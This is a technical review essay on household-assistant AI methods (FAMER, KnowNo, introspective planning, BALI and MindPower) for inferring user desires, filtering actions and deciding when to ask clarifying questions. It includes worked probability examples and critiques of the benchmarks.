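*Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Embodied Agent-Human Adaptation* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents FAMER, a framework for language-model assistants that uses inferred desires to filter out irrelevant actions. The paper is a retitled revision of *From Strangers to Assistants*. Its example of a snack request shows how FAMER's parts work together.

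Goal confirmation establishes what the user has already decided. If the assistant asked about the cupcake and the user agreed, the cupcake is a confirmed goal, and the assistant has no reason to ask about it again.

When part of the user's goal is still unknown, FAMER uses their hints to infer what kind of thing they want and why. For example, a user who has agreed to the cupcake and mentioned something crunchy probably also wants the cereal, the chips or the apple.

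The action filter then removes actions that don't serve the inferred desire. For example, it would remove fetching the wine but keep fetching the chips. This is a hard filter, which either keeps an action or removes it, so its output doesn't distinguish a nearly certain action from an unlikely one. The planner would have to get that information another way.

Before asking a question, FAMER uses reflection to check whether the information it already has provides the answer. If the user has asked for something sweet and crunchy, for example, "Would you like something sweet?" is redundant. "Is the crunchy one a fruit?" would still help, because it separates the apple from the cereal and the chips. If the three are equally likely, the answer removes about 0.9 bits of uncertainty on average. Reflection doesn't calculate whether a new answer would be worth interrupting the user.

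Memory carries goal-relevant information, such as where objects are, from one episode to the next. Suppose the chips could be in any of six cupboards. An assistant with no memory opens 3.5 cupboards on average before it finds them. An assistant that remembers where the chips were last time opens 1.6 on average if there is an 80 percent chance that they are still there. Even this imperfect memory cuts the search by more than half, provided the assistant checks the remembered cupboard first and keeps looking if it is empty.

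Memory and filtering also affect each other. An assistant that remembers only what mattered to earlier goals may not know where the milk is when a user first wants some, so it has to search. This is slower but does no lasting damage. Remembering a mistaken inference about the user is worse. If the assistant wrongly concludes in the first episode that the user never drinks anything with a snack, and remembers this as fact, the filter can wrongly rule out drinks in every later episode.

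### The test in HA-Desire

GPT-4o plays the user and is instructed to hint at the user's desires without naming them. Five attributes with three levels each allow 243 profiles. Each user stays for three episodes, so the assistant can use what it learned in the first.

If the user wants $N$ items, each correct item adds $1/N$ to the score and each wrong one subtracts $1/(2N)$. A perfect delivery therefore scores 1 however many items there are. With four wanted items, each correct one is worth 0.25 and each wrong one costs 0.125. Fetching an item with probability $p$ of being right changes the expected score by

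$$\frac{p}{N} - \frac{1-p}{2N} = \frac{3p-1}{2N}$$

The break-even chance is therefore one in three for any $N$, not only for two items.

Wang and colleagues compared FAMER with three existing methods. MHP is a conventional planner that searches through possible sequences of actions. CoELA is a language-model agent with separate parts for memory, communication and planning, designed for cooperation on a stated task. ProAgent is another language-model agent, built for a cooperative cooking game, that predicts a teammate's intentions and adapts to them. FAMER improved on these methods in both task performance and communication, and its scores were close to the maximum.

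In the latest version of the paper, again retitled, as *Communication-Efficient Desire Alignment for Proactive Embodied Human–Agent Interaction*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report improvements in task success and interaction efficiency across household tasks and with different language models. This makes it less likely that the gains depend on one model's quirks, but it doesn't show which part of FAMER produces them.

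Comparing against the baselines doesn't settle that either. None of the three was built for a user who keeps the wanted items secret and gives hints, so a method designed for this situation ought to beat them. The comparison is good evidence that an assistant benefits from paying attention to desires, but weak evidence for any particular way of doing so.

In an ablation, researchers remove part of a system to measure how much it contributes. FAMER's "without desire" variant removes goal confirmation, desire inference and the action filter together, so it can't isolate the filter's effect. The assistant might score lower because it forgets what the user agreed to, misreads the hints, or has to choose from a longer list of actions. A cleaner test would keep confirmation and inference, and compare how the planner performs with the full list of actions and with the filtered one. Since the researchers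 know each user's hidden goal, they could also count how often the filter removed an action the user needed. That count would be more useful than the overall score to a builder deciding whether to add a filter.

HA-Desire also makes filtering easier than it would be in a real home, because the assistant knows the candidate items and how many of them the user wants. Once it has the list of ten snacks, it can ignore the lamps and the books without inferring anything about the user. Choosing two of the ten snacks gives 45 possible pairs, or about 5.5 bits of uncertainty if all are equally likely. If the assistant didn't know how many snacks the user wanted, there would be 1,024 possible selections, or 10 bits. If it knew the number but had no candidate list, choosing two items from 200 objects would give 19,900 pairs, or about 14.3 bits.

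A system that already scores near the maximum has little room to improve, so it is hard to measure what an extra module adds. A filter that occasionally removes a wanted item might also have little effect on the average score, if the simulated user's hints are clear enough to make such mistakes rare.

Using GPT-4o as the only user is another reason for caution. *Lost in Simulation* reports that agents' success rates on simulated retail tasks varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the customer. Housework may differ from retail, but a difference that large could easily hide the effect of one module in a system that already scores near the top. An assistant that runs on a language model may also share the simulated user's associations, so it can probably guess what that user means by "something comforting" more easily than what a tired person means by it.

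### What a cut-off can cost

A filter needs a cutoff, such as removing every item with less than a 10 percent chance of being wanted. In the invented numbers for "something sweet and crunchy", each of the three crunchy items has a 31 percent chance after the hint, each of the four sweet ones 24 percent, and each of the three drinks 3 percent. The chances for all ten items add up to about 200 percent because the user wants two items. This cutoff removes the drinks, which reduces the number of possible pairs from 45 to 21.

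The user has about a 9 percent chance of wanting at least one of the three drinks, even though each seems safe to leave out on its own. Filtering out all three therefore makes a perfect delivery impossible for roughly one user in eleven. The assistant also still needs another hint to decide what to fetch, because no remaining item reaches the one-in-three chance at which fetching becomes worthwhile.

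Now suppose the user wants cereal with milk, but the assistant estimates an 8 percent chance that they want milk. Fetching the milk would lower the expected score by 0.19. If the assistant had to make its final choice immediately, the filter would do no harm, because leaving the milk in the fridge is the right decision on the evidence so far.

The harm comes when the evidence changes. Suppose the user says, "I don't want it dry," and someone who wants milk is 20 times as likely to say this as someone who doesn't. An assistant that kept the probability of milk at 8 percent now raises it to 63 percent and should fetch the milk. An assistant that set the probability to zero when it fell below the cut-off can't raise it again, because under Bayes' rule zero stays at zero however clear the later hints are. Its best possible score is then 0.5, for bringing only the cereal. If it knows that the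 user wants two items and brings pudding as the second, its score drops to 0.25.

Much of this damage can be avoided if the filter removes actions only for the current turn, leaves the belief about what the user wants unchanged, and starts again from the full list after every new hint. Milk would then come back as soon as its probability passed 10 percent. But the filter can still remove actions that would produce the evidence needed to bring an item back. If it removes offering the user a drink, or opening the fridge while they watch, the assistant loses a way to find out whether they want milk.

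Inaccurate probabilities make the problem worse. If an overconfident language model squares the odds, for example, a true probability of 20 percent becomes about 6 percent, and a filter with a 10 percent cut-off removes an item it should have kept. A model that only labels actions "relevant" or "irrelevant" also has a cut-off, but the builder can't see or adjust it.

Separating confirmed goals from inferred ones limits the harm from a wrong guess. Suppose the user wants cereal and milk but has confirmed only the cereal, and the assistant guesses that the other item is chocolate syrup. If it records the syrup as a confirmed goal, the filter can remove everything else, including the milk, and the assistant brings the cereal and the syrup and scores 0.25. If it records the syrup as a guess, it can bring the cereal for a certain half point and keep considering the milk until the user says more.

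Separating confirmed goals from inferred ones also keeps the cereal in the order. If the system held both in a single belief, a later remark about being thirsty could lower the probability of cereal enough for the filter to remove it, even though the user has already asked for it. If confirmed goals are exempt from the filter, a mistaken inference can only affect the unconfirmed half of the order. With one item correct and one left to choose, the worst result is 0.25, compared with −0.5 for two wrong items.

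The assistant should probably not treat even a confirmed goal as certain. People sometimes agree out of politeness or because they misheard, or change their minds when they see the cereal box. The assistant can let the user cancel a confirmed goal without letting its own inferences override it.

### Adding up the goals before discarding actions

Cutting unlikely goals one at a time can also remove an action that is quite likely to help. Suppose a user comes in from the garden, and the assistant thinks there is a 30 percent chance they will make a sandwich and a 30 percent chance they will make a fruit salad. The other 40 percent is divided among five cold drinks, at 8 percent each. A 10 percent cut-off removes all five drinks, and the sandwich and the fruit salad rise to 50 percent each.

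| Action | Goals it helps with | Chance that it helps | Chance after cutting goals under 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a knife | Sandwich, fruit salad | 60% | 100% |
| Get a glass | Any of the five drinks | 40% | 0% |
| Get the bread | Sandwich | 30% | 50% |
| Get the juice | Juice | 8% | 0% |

The filter removes the glass and keeps the bread, even though the glass is more likely to be useful. It also makes the knife look certain to help, when there is a 40 percent chance that it won't. An assistant that asks questions only when it is unsure would therefore not ask.

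The remedy is to add up the goals first. An action's chance of helping is the combined probability of all the goals it serves:

$$r(a) = \sum_g b(g)\,h(a,g)$$

Here $h(a,g)$ is 1 if action $a$ helps with goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. Applying the 10 percent cut-off to $r(a)$ instead of to each goal keeps the glass under consideration. If the assistant replaces $h$ with the time or effort the action would save, it weighs actions by their expected benefit, much as CLIPS does.

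NOPA (neurally-guided online probabilistic assistance; Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) uses a related idea in a simulated household, where a helper watches another agent carry out a task and tries to speed up the work while still inferring the goal. A neural network proposes possible goals, and inverse planning checks how well each one explains the agent's actions. The helper then looks for subgoals worth completing given its uncertainty about the overall goal. While several goals remain plausible, this favours subgoals that many of them share. In tests, the helper updated its inferences as it watched and adapted its plans to how uncertain it was.

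This allows the helper to be useful early. If someone might be laying the table for breakfast or dinner, putting out plates helps in either case. By the time the plates are on the table, the person may have taken out the coffee or the wine, which would suggest which meal it is. A helper that filtered actions using only the most likely meal would have had to choose between breakfast and dinner sooner.

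NOPA also considers only some of the possible goals at once. It uses a particle filter, which represents a belief by a limited number of guesses, called particles, and keeps the ones that fit the evidence. If particles are drawn at random, a goal with an 8 percent chance will have no particle about 19 percent of the time with 20 particles, and about 1.5 percent of the time with 50. A missing goal can come back if the network proposes it again, whereas a permanent filter would keep it out. The helper also eventually runs out of subgoals that the possible goals share. Once the plates are on the table, it has to choose between the coffee and the wine, keep watching, or ask.

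Weighing everything has a cost too, since it requires the calculation that a filter was supposed to avoid. A reasonable compromise is to use a filter to remove only the very unlikely actions and weigh the rest by probability. The builder can set the cut-off by comparing two costs. Removing an item makes sense if

$$p \times L < c$$

where $p$ is the probability that the user wants the item, $L$ is what they lose if it becomes unavailable, and $c$ is the cost of keeping it on the planner's list. In the snack task, $L$ is half a point, so a 10 percent cut-off is justified only if one extra item on the list costs at least 0.05 points in slower or worse planning. With ten items, that is hard to believe. With 200 objects, most of which have less than one chance in a thousand of being wanted, the expected loss from removing each of them is under 0.0005 points, and filtering is easy to defend.

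### From a mental state to an action

Filtering and weighting both rely on the assistant to turn an inference about the user into the right action. *MindPower* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tests how well vision-language models, which take in images or video as well as text, do this on a benchmark of 590 scenarios in simulated homes. In 390 of them, someone has a false belief about where something is or what has happened, and in the other 200, the model has to infer what someone is trying to do and help them do it.

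In one scenario, Alice puts an apple on the kitchen table and leaves. David comes in and moves the apple to the fridge. Alice then returns and walks around. The model has to write out six steps: its perceptions, its beliefs about the situation and about what Alice believes, its goal for her, its intention, its decision, and its actions. It should infer that Alice is looking for the apple and thinks it is still on the table. The reference answer ends with four actions: walk to the fridge, open it, pick up the apple and walk to Alice.

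This benchmark uses "desire" slightly differently, to mean the robot's own aim, such as helping Alice get her apple back. The user's wish appears mostly in the belief step.

Zhang and colleagues used 80 percent of the scenarios for training and 20 percent for testing. In the table below, the belief, desire, intention and decision scores measure how close the model's text is in meaning to the reference text, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column gives the percentage of the reference actions that the model's answer included. Zhang and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small, openly available model, before and after training it on the benchmark.

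| | Belief | Desire | Intention | Decision | Correct actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 61.8 | 53.7 | 52.9 | 56.7 | 26.3 |
| GPT-4o | 39.5 | 32.8 | 29.6 | 34.4 | 2.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36.8 | 30.2 | 30.3 | 33.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, no extra training | 28.4 | 22.9 | 23.2 | 26.6 | 0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on examples | 42.5 | 37.8 | 39.5 | 43.8 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on examples and with rewards | 46.5 | 45.8 | 42.6 | 47.1 | 15.4 |

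GPT-4o's score falls from 34.4 to 2.9, but the two columns measure different things and people's scores fall as well, so it is fairer to compare each model with people at the same step. GPT-4o reached 56 to 64 percent of the human score on the four written steps, but only 11 percent on the actions. The fully trained model reached 83 percent of the human score on the decision and 59 percent on the actions. GPT-4o was already behind people on the written steps, but it fell furthest behind when it had to turn its decision into concrete actions.

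Part of that loss comes from the scoring. Nine trained people included only about a quarter of the reference actions, which suggests that many sensible answers don't match the reference. For example, telling Alice that her apple is in the fridge would solve her problem but score nothing. Some models also wrote instructions that no robot could carry out, such as "scan" or "identify", and got zero.

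The action score doesn't measure whether a model leaves out irrelevant actions, because it counts how many of the reference actions appear in the answer and subtracts nothing for extra ones. If the reference actions were opening the fridge and fetching the apple, a model that also washed the dishes would still get full marks. On a second score, which takes the order of the actions into account, people got 19.4, the fully trained model got 11.8, and the models without extra training got about 2 or below.

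Writing out the mental states seemed to help GPT-4o. It included only 0.8 percent of the reference actions when it gave its decision and actions directly, and 0.9 percent when it used ordinary step-by-step reasoning. Its decision score was 1.2 points lower without any written reasoning, and 4.9 points lower with ordinary reasoning, than when it wrote out mental states. These are small differences from a very low base. The test set has about 118 scenarios, so if each has around four reference actions, as in Alice's case, writing out mental states added roughly ten actions across the whole test.

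Training on examples made a much bigger difference, raising Qwen's share of correct actions from 0.2 to 10.5 percent. Zhang and colleagues then raised it to 15.4 percent with reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for matching the reference reasoning and actions and for keeping the steps in the right order. With the rewards but not the examples, the share was only 0.4 percent. As with FISER, the trained model had learned from scenarios from the same source as the test, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had not. Those two models are also well behind current ones.

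Filtering actions by inferred desires would worsen the kind of errors Zhang and colleagues describe. The models often based their guesses about what a person wanted on the room instead of on what the person did. In a kitchen, a model might predict that a person wanted to clean the kitchenware when they were looking for something that someone else had taken. When a man in a wheelchair was trying to reach a distant cup, GPT-4o inferred that he wanted to open the fridge, and the untrained Qwen model inferred that he was hungry. An assistant that used either guess to rule out actions might well rule out handing him the cup.

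A model could reason coherently and still choose the wrong actions. Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate each answer out of 10 for whether its steps followed from one another, were complete and precise, and took the robot's point of view in helping the person. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller relative of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 8.7, higher than the 8.2 people scored, but included only 1.4 percent of the reference actions. A builder who relied on coherence to decide when a model could discard actions would therefore have trusted Gemini 2.5 Flash more than the people.

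## Asking when uncertainty is high

An action filter can leave several sensible actions, and the assistant then has to pick one or ask. The simplest rule is to ask whenever a measure of its uncertainty exceeds a threshold. In a method called KnowNo, the assistant asks if more than one plausible next action remains. In BALI, the assistant measures how widely its belief is spread over the user's possible goals, and asks if the spread exceeds a threshold that depends on how recently it last asked.

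### KnowNo: asking when more than one action remains

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) presents KnowNo, a method for robots that plan with a language model. In its main example, a user says "place the bowl in the microwave" when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are on the counter. The instruction fits both, but the metal one could start a fire.

KnowNo has four steps.

1. A language model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes four different candidate actions. The program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the list.
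2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which option is correct. The probabilities it gives to the five letters serve as the options' scores.
3. The robot drops every option that scores below a threshold.
4. If exactly one option remains, the robot carries it out. If not, it asks the user for help.

The multiple-choice format stops an option's length from affecting its score. A language model's probability for a sentence tends to fall with every extra word, so an action that takes longer to describe would look less likely. When Ren and colleagues scored whole sentences on requests with vague numbers, such as "a few blocks", the robot asked for help every time, compared with 79 percent of the time when they scored the letters labeling the options.

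### Setting the threshold from past cases

A builder can't simply set the threshold at 0.9 and expect the robot to be right 90 percent of the time, because language models are often overconfident. KnowNo sets it by conformal prediction, which uses the scores that the model gave to the right answers in earlier cases. The builder collects $N$ scenarios, labels the right action in each, and chooses an acceptable error rate $\varepsilon$. The threshold is then the $k$-th highest score among the right answers, where

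$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$$

and the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose there are nine scenarios, and the model gave the right actions these scores:

0.95, 0.92, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.30, 0.12

For a target of 80 percent, $k$ is 8, so the threshold is 0.30. Suppose a user asks for something crunchy, and the model scores the chips 0.55, the cereal 0.33 and the apple 0.07. The chips and the cereal are both above the threshold, so the robot asks which one the user wants. If the scores were 0.68 for the chips and 0.22 for the cereal, it would fetch the chips without asking. With a target of 90 percent, the threshold drops to 0.12 and the robot asks in both cases. For a target of 95 percent, $k$ would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the builder would have to label at least 19 scenarios in total.

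The method works because, if the new scenario comes from the same source as the nine old ones, the score of its right action is equally likely to take any of the ten places when ranked with the nine old scores. It passes the threshold if it is in the top eight, which happens at least 80 percent of the time.

This argument holds even if the model's scores are inaccurate. A weak model gives right answers lower scores, which lowers the threshold, so more options pass and the robot asks more often. Ren and colleagues saw this when they replaced Google's PaLM 2-L with GPT-3.5, which was biased towards the letters D and E. The robot still reached its target of 85 percent, but it asked in 86 percent of cases instead of 67 percent.

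The 80 percent is also an average over all the calibration sets the builder might have collected. The true rate for a given set typically differs from the target by about 12 percentage points with nine scenarios and about 2 points with 400. Ren and colleagues used 400 and set the threshold slightly lower than the target alone would require. This let more options pass and left only a 1 percent chance that a calibration set would fall short of the target. Labelling the 400 scenarios took about an hour and a half for tasks with one step and four hours for tasks with several.

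Tasks with several steps need a different calibration because errors compound. A robot with an independent 85 percent chance of getting each of three steps right completes the whole task only 61 percent of the time. KnowNo therefore gives each calibration task a single score, which is the lowest score that any correct action in the task received. A threshold based on these scores applies to the whole task.

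### What the guarantee covers

Conformal prediction guarantees that the right action will be among the remaining options at the chosen rate. To extend this guarantee to task completion, Ren and colleagues assume that the user always picks the right option when the robot offers it, that the text description of the scene is correct, and that the robot can physically carry out the chosen action. The last assumption did not always hold in their kitchen test, where the robot's movements succeeded about 86 percent of the time. The robot planned correctly in 87 percent of cases but completed the task in only 76 percent.

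The guarantee is an average over scenarios and doesn't apply to each request. If 15 percent of a user's requests are ambiguous, a robot could get all of those wrong and still meet a target of 85 percent by getting every clear request right. Similarly, a threshold calibrated on many households could work badly for one of them. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the robot to put the soda in the drawer, when there are two sodas on the counter and two drawers below it. KnowNo kept only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer, and didn't ask. The choice happened to be right, but Ren and colleagues attribute it to the model's bias towards top drawers.

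The guarantee no longer holds when the domain changes. If a builder calibrates the robot on sodas and snacks in an office kitchen and then sends it to a home with a baby, the new scores no longer come from the same distribution as the old ones. They may all be lower, in which case the right action will fall below the threshold more often than planned. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) adds that even within one domain, the guarantee covers which options remain, not how bad the consequences of a wrong action would be.

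A rule can still perform well without the guarantee. Derner calibrated a rule of this kind on 432 household instructions and tested it unchanged on instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot. The test deducted 1 point for a needless question, 5 for carrying out an ambiguous instruction and 20 for carrying out an unsafe one. In the new domains, the rule lost an average of 0.053 points per instruction, compared with 0.052 for Derner's own method. Models that were simply told to choose between acting, asking and refusing lost 0.308. The rule's worst result with any of the models was a loss of 0.210, compared with 0.138 for Derner's method, so a builder can't assume that the threshold will carry over to every model.

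Derner also had to replace the scores, because many current proprietary models don't reveal the probabilities of individual letters. He instead asked each model the same question ten times and counted the answers. Depending on the model and its settings, all ten answers agreed on 74 to 98 percent of the calibration instructions. Scores like these are nearly all-or-nothing, so a threshold can't distinguish much between them.

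### How often the robot asked

Ren and colleagues ran two main tests on real robots, both with PaLM 2-L, a 2023 model. In the first, an arm sorted three toy foods by whether a simulated person liked them, but the instruction gave only some of that person's preferences. In the second, a mobile robot fetched, stored and threw away things in an office kitchen. They compared KnowNo with a rule that uses the model's scores directly, adding options from the highest score down until the scores sum to a set level. They adjusted that level so that the robots planned equally well with either method.

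| | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 92% of tasks |
| Sorting food, adding up scores | 76% | 72% | 100% of tasks |
| Sorting food, never asking | 41% | 38% | 0% |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% of tasks |
| Kitchen, adding up scores | 87% | 75% | 81% of tasks |
| Kitchen, never asking | 62% | 51% | 0% |

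In the kitchen tasks, KnowNo's questions raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points. It asked in 67 of every 100 tasks, or about 2.7 times for each extra correct plan, and many of these questions made no difference to the plan. The test included many ambiguous requests by design, so a robot in an ordinary kitchen should need to ask less often.

### What introspective planning changed

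Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, measured how often a robot using KnowNo asked about a clear request, and how often it was wrong when it was certain. The help rate alone doesn't show how many questions were unnecessary, since a robot that asks in two-thirds of cases may be doing well if two-thirds of the requests are ambiguous.

Their own method gives the language model worked examples to reason from. For each of 400 practice tasks, people mark the valid actions, and the model explains why they are valid. For a new request, the program adds the three most similar practice tasks and their explanations to the prompt. The model then reasons about which actions would be valid now. It can name them directly or score them for conformal prediction, as in KnowNo.

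The table below shows results in percent for GPT-4 Turbo on 200 kitchen requests, some of which involved hazards such as a plastic tray in an oven. "Success" means the right action was among the options the robot kept. The target for both conformal methods was 85 percent.

| Method | Success | Asked | Asked when the request was clear | Wrong when certain | Kept exactly the valid options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
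| KnowNo | 84.5 | 77.5 | 51.3 | 35.3 | 37.5 |
| Model lists the plausible options | 82.5 | 63.0 | 3.8 | 36.2 | 73.5 |
| Introspective planning, conformal | 87.5 | 63.0 | 6.4 | 21.6 | 58.0 |
| Introspective planning, direct | 96.5 | 67.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 93.0 |

KnowNo asked for clarification on about half of the clear requests, and was wrong in about a third of the cases where it was certain. The worked examples reduced both errors. Another method also retrieved examples, but had the model explain them without seeing the valid actions. It kept exactly the valid options 81.5 percent of the time, so retrieval explains part of the improvement. However, it was wrong in 26.1 percent of the cases where it was certain, compared with 3.8 percent for direct introspective planning. Liang and colleagues attribute the higher error rate to misleading explanations, which the model produced because it had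 no human labels to guide it.

The conformal version, which has a statistical guarantee, did worse than the direct version, which has none. Its lower success rate is partly by design, since a target of 85 percent allows errors in 15 percent of cases. But it also asked needless questions about 6.4 percent of the clear requests, while the direct version asked none.

One reason may be that conformal prediction applies a single threshold to very different requests. If four snacks would all be valid, a good model might score each at 0.25. If only the chips are valid, it might score them at 0.70 and the cereal at 0.25. A threshold of 0.25 keeps the cereal in both cases, although it is valid only in the first. Liang and colleagues tried a version that scored whole sets of valid options, but it kept too many.

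In Ren and colleagues' simulated tests of KnowNo, asking the model to list the plausible options was the worst method. A year later, with GPT-4 Turbo, the same approach came within two points of KnowNo's success rate and asked far fewer needless questions (second row of the table). For a builder with a strong model, it is worth trying before collecting hundreds of calibration cases, although it offers no way to set the error rate.

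Liang and colleagues also tested KnowNo on 100 scenes with unfamiliar objects and instructions, again with a target of 85 percent. It succeeded in 80 percent with GPT-3.5 and 85 percent with GPT-4 Turbo. With only 100 scenes, the five-point shortfall with GPT-3.5 could easily be chance, so this test doesn't show that performance falls sharply when the scenes change.

### BALI: asking about the goal

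KnowNo considers only the next action and bases it on what the user has said. BALI, which Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues describe in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, infers what the user is trying to make from both their words and their actions. It was designed for tasks such as cooking, in which the person and the robot take turns.

After each action the person takes, a language model updates a one-sentence summary of the likely dish, the stage of the work and the sensible next steps. This keeps the robot from overreacting to a single odd action. The model then lists and scores the dishes that fit the summary, the person's stated preferences and their actions so far. As in GOOD, the list changes with the evidence, so the robot doesn't need a fixed set of recipes.

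To choose its own action, the robot builds a tree of possible action sequences in which it and the person take turns. At every branching point, a language model prunes actions that don't fit the likely dishes and the stated preferences. If it keeps five of 30 possible actions each time, 625 sequences of four actions remain instead of 810,000. The model repeats the pruning from scratch every turn, so an action it removed earlier can come back when the evidence changes.

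The robot then scores each remaining action by how well it suits all the likely dishes and preferences together:

$$S(a) = \sum_{g} w_g F_g(a) + \sum_{l} w_l F_l(a)$$

Here $F_g(a)$ is how strongly dish $g$ calls for action $a$, $F_l(a)$ is the same for a preference $l$ such as "healthy", and the weights $w$ set how much each dish or preference counts. Cutting fruit, for example, scores well if both a parfait and fruit oatmeal are likely. The robot adds up the action scores in each sequence, carries out the first action of the highest-scoring sequence, and plans again on its next turn. The builder chooses the weights. Unless they reflect how likely each dish is, an unlikely dish can influence the robot as much as a likely one.

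### When BALI asks

BALI treats interruptions as more costly soon after a question. The cost jumps to a maximum, $C_{\max}$, when the robot asks something, then falls in a straight line to a minimum, $C_{\min}$, over a period $T_q$. At a time $\Delta t$ after the last question, with $\Delta t$ less than $T_q$, it is

$$C_q = C_{\max} - (C_{\max} - C_{\min})\,\frac{\Delta t}{T_q}$$

After that period, it stays at the minimum. The robot asks when the entropy of its belief exceeds this cost multiplied by the logarithm of the number of likely goals, $n$. Dividing both sides by that logarithm gives

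$$\frac{H(g)}{\log n} > C_q$$

The left side is the normalised entropy, which is 0 when the robot is certain and 1 when all the goals are equally likely.

Suppose the robot assigns a 70 percent probability to the person making oatmeal, and 10 percent each to a parfait, a smoothie and a fruit salad. The entropy is 1.36 bits. The maximum for four goals is 2 bits, so the normalised entropy is about 0.68, and the robot asks only if this is above a threshold. Say the threshold starts at 0.9 after a question and falls by 0.1 each turn until it reaches 0.3. It is 0.8 after one turn and 0.7 after two, so the robot doesn't ask. After three turns it is 0.6, and the robot asks.

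Dividing by the logarithm of the number of goals can stop the robot from asking when unlikely goals are added. If the robot considers only oatmeal and a parfait, and both are equally likely, the normalised entropy is 1. If the language model then adds six far-fetched dishes with almost no probability, the entropy barely changes, but its maximum rises from 1 bit to 3. The normalised entropy falls to about a third, so a robot that would have asked may no longer do so, although it is just as uncertain between oatmeal and a parfait. Removing goals with negligible probability before calculating the entropy would avoid this.

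### Which question BALI asks

Once BALI has decided to ask, it considers questions about food preferences, ingredients and appliances, along with the possible answers to each. For every answer, it uses Bayes' rule to work out what it would believe next. The likelihood of an answer given a dish comes from the same kind of score as before. Oatmeal goes strongly with "warm" and weakly with "chilled", for instance, and a parfait the reverse. BALI then picks the question with the largest expected drop in entropy:

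$$\Delta H = H(g) - \sum_{\text{ans}} P(\text{ans})\, H(g \mid \text{ans})$$

For simplicity, Ghose and colleagues assume that all answers to a question are equally likely. That can lead the robot to choose the wrong question. Suppose, for example, that only the oatmeal among the same four dishes is warm.

| Question | Expected drop if answers are equally likely | Expected drop with the real chances |
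|---|---|---|
| "Do you want something warm or chilled?" | 0.56 bits | 0.88 bits |
| "Are you making a fruit salad?" | 0.86 bits | 0.47 bits |

The assumption makes the fruit salad question look better, because a yes would identify the dish and BALI gives that answer a 50 percent chance, when its real chance is 10 percent. The temperature question is nearly twice as informative, because the answer has a 70 percent chance of being "warm", which would leave only the oatmeal. The assistant can correct this with information it already has. For each answer, it can multiply the probability of every dish by the chance that someone making it would give that answer, then add up the results to get the answer's probability.

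### The cooking experiments

In Ghose and colleagues' simulation, a program played a person preparing one of 30 dishes, including pastas, stews, salads and smoothies. The recipes averaged about 23 steps. The program first stated two preferences, such as "sweet" and "breakfast", and there were 967 trials, one for each pair of preferences that suited at least one dish. In the main test, the robot had no list of the possible dishes.

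The researchers compared BALI with three other approaches. In the first, a language model chose actions from the person's preferences alone, with no planning. The second used only the person's actions. The third, GOOD, inferred the goal from dialogue and chose actions without looking ahead. The small language model was Phi-4-mini, and the large one was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Method | Extra steps | Right dish ranked first | Right dish in top three |
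|---|---|---|---|
| Language model only (small) | 13.1 | 56% | 87% |
| Language model only (large) | 11.4 | 45% | 75% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% | 87% |
| GOOD | 13.4 | 57% | 90% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% | 98% |
| BALI with questions (small) | 4.1 | 75% | 99% |
| BALI with questions (large) | 3.1 | 79% | 99% |

BALI achieved most of its reduction in extra steps without asking questions. It wasted 4.9 steps per meal when it asked none, while the other approaches wasted more than 11. Its top guess was the right dish about as often as GOOD's, so its advantage probably came mainly from planning ahead and choosing actions that suited several likely dishes.

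Asking questions raised BALI's share of correct first guesses by about 20 percentage points but saved only one or two further steps. BALI asked 1.9 questions per meal on average, so each question saved between 0.4 and 0.9 of a step, depending on the language model used in the version without questions. If answering a question takes the person as long as a cooking step, the questions took more time than they saved.

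When the robot had the full list of 30 dishes, BALI made 1.9 unnecessary steps without questions and 1.6 with them. Ghose and colleagues also gave it recorded ways to prepare each dish and a classifier trained on 300,000 action sequences. This version made 0.12 unnecessary steps without questions and none with them. It asked only 1.2 questions per meal, which raised its share of correct first guesses from 68 to 95 percent. Questions seem to help most when the assistant has a good model of what each answer implies. Here that model came from counting recorded recipes instead of from a language model's judgement, but few households could supply such records.

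In the main test, BALI with questions reportedly made its last wrong guess, on average, only 6 to 7 percent of the way through a meal. That would make it right at least 93 percent of the time, which is hard to reconcile with its accuracy of 75 to 79 percent. Surprisingly, it also named the right dish more often when it didn't know the possible dishes than when it had only the list of them (64 percent), perhaps because a guess in the robot's own words was more easily counted as correct. The number of extra steps is therefore safer evidence than the figures on guessing.

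The experiment also doesn't test whether the entropy rule picks good moments to ask, because it only compares asking under the rule with not asking at all. A robot that asked two questions at the start of every meal might have done just as well, and that comparison would be easy to run. The simulated person also made no mistakes and never changed their mind about the dish.

Ghose and colleagues then tried BALI on a real robot arm with three members of their research group who had not worked on the project. The participants cooked with mock ingredients, such as coloured beads for liquids, and described their actions aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise them on video. One asked for "something quick" and began making a smoothie, but the robot started blending before all the ingredients were there. Another asked for "something healthy" and fetched vegetables. The robot asked whether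 they would use the pan or the bowl and correctly inferred from the answer that they were making a salad, but it also poured in oil that the participant didn't want. These trials show that the system can run on a robot, but three participants are too few to show how well it works. The system took 12 to 14 seconds per turn, which would add about five minutes to a 23-step recipe.

### When uncertainty is a poor reason to ask

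BALI's rule has the robot ask when its total uncertainty outweighs the penalty for interrupting, although the paper describes the rule as weighing the expected information from an answer against that penalty. The total includes uncertainty that no available question would remove. Suppose four stews are equally likely and the robot can ask only about appliances. All four need the stove, so no answer would help, but the robot still asks because the normalised entropy is 1. Comparing the penalty with $\Delta H$ for the best question would prevent this, and BALI already calculates $\Delta H$ when it chooses what to ask.

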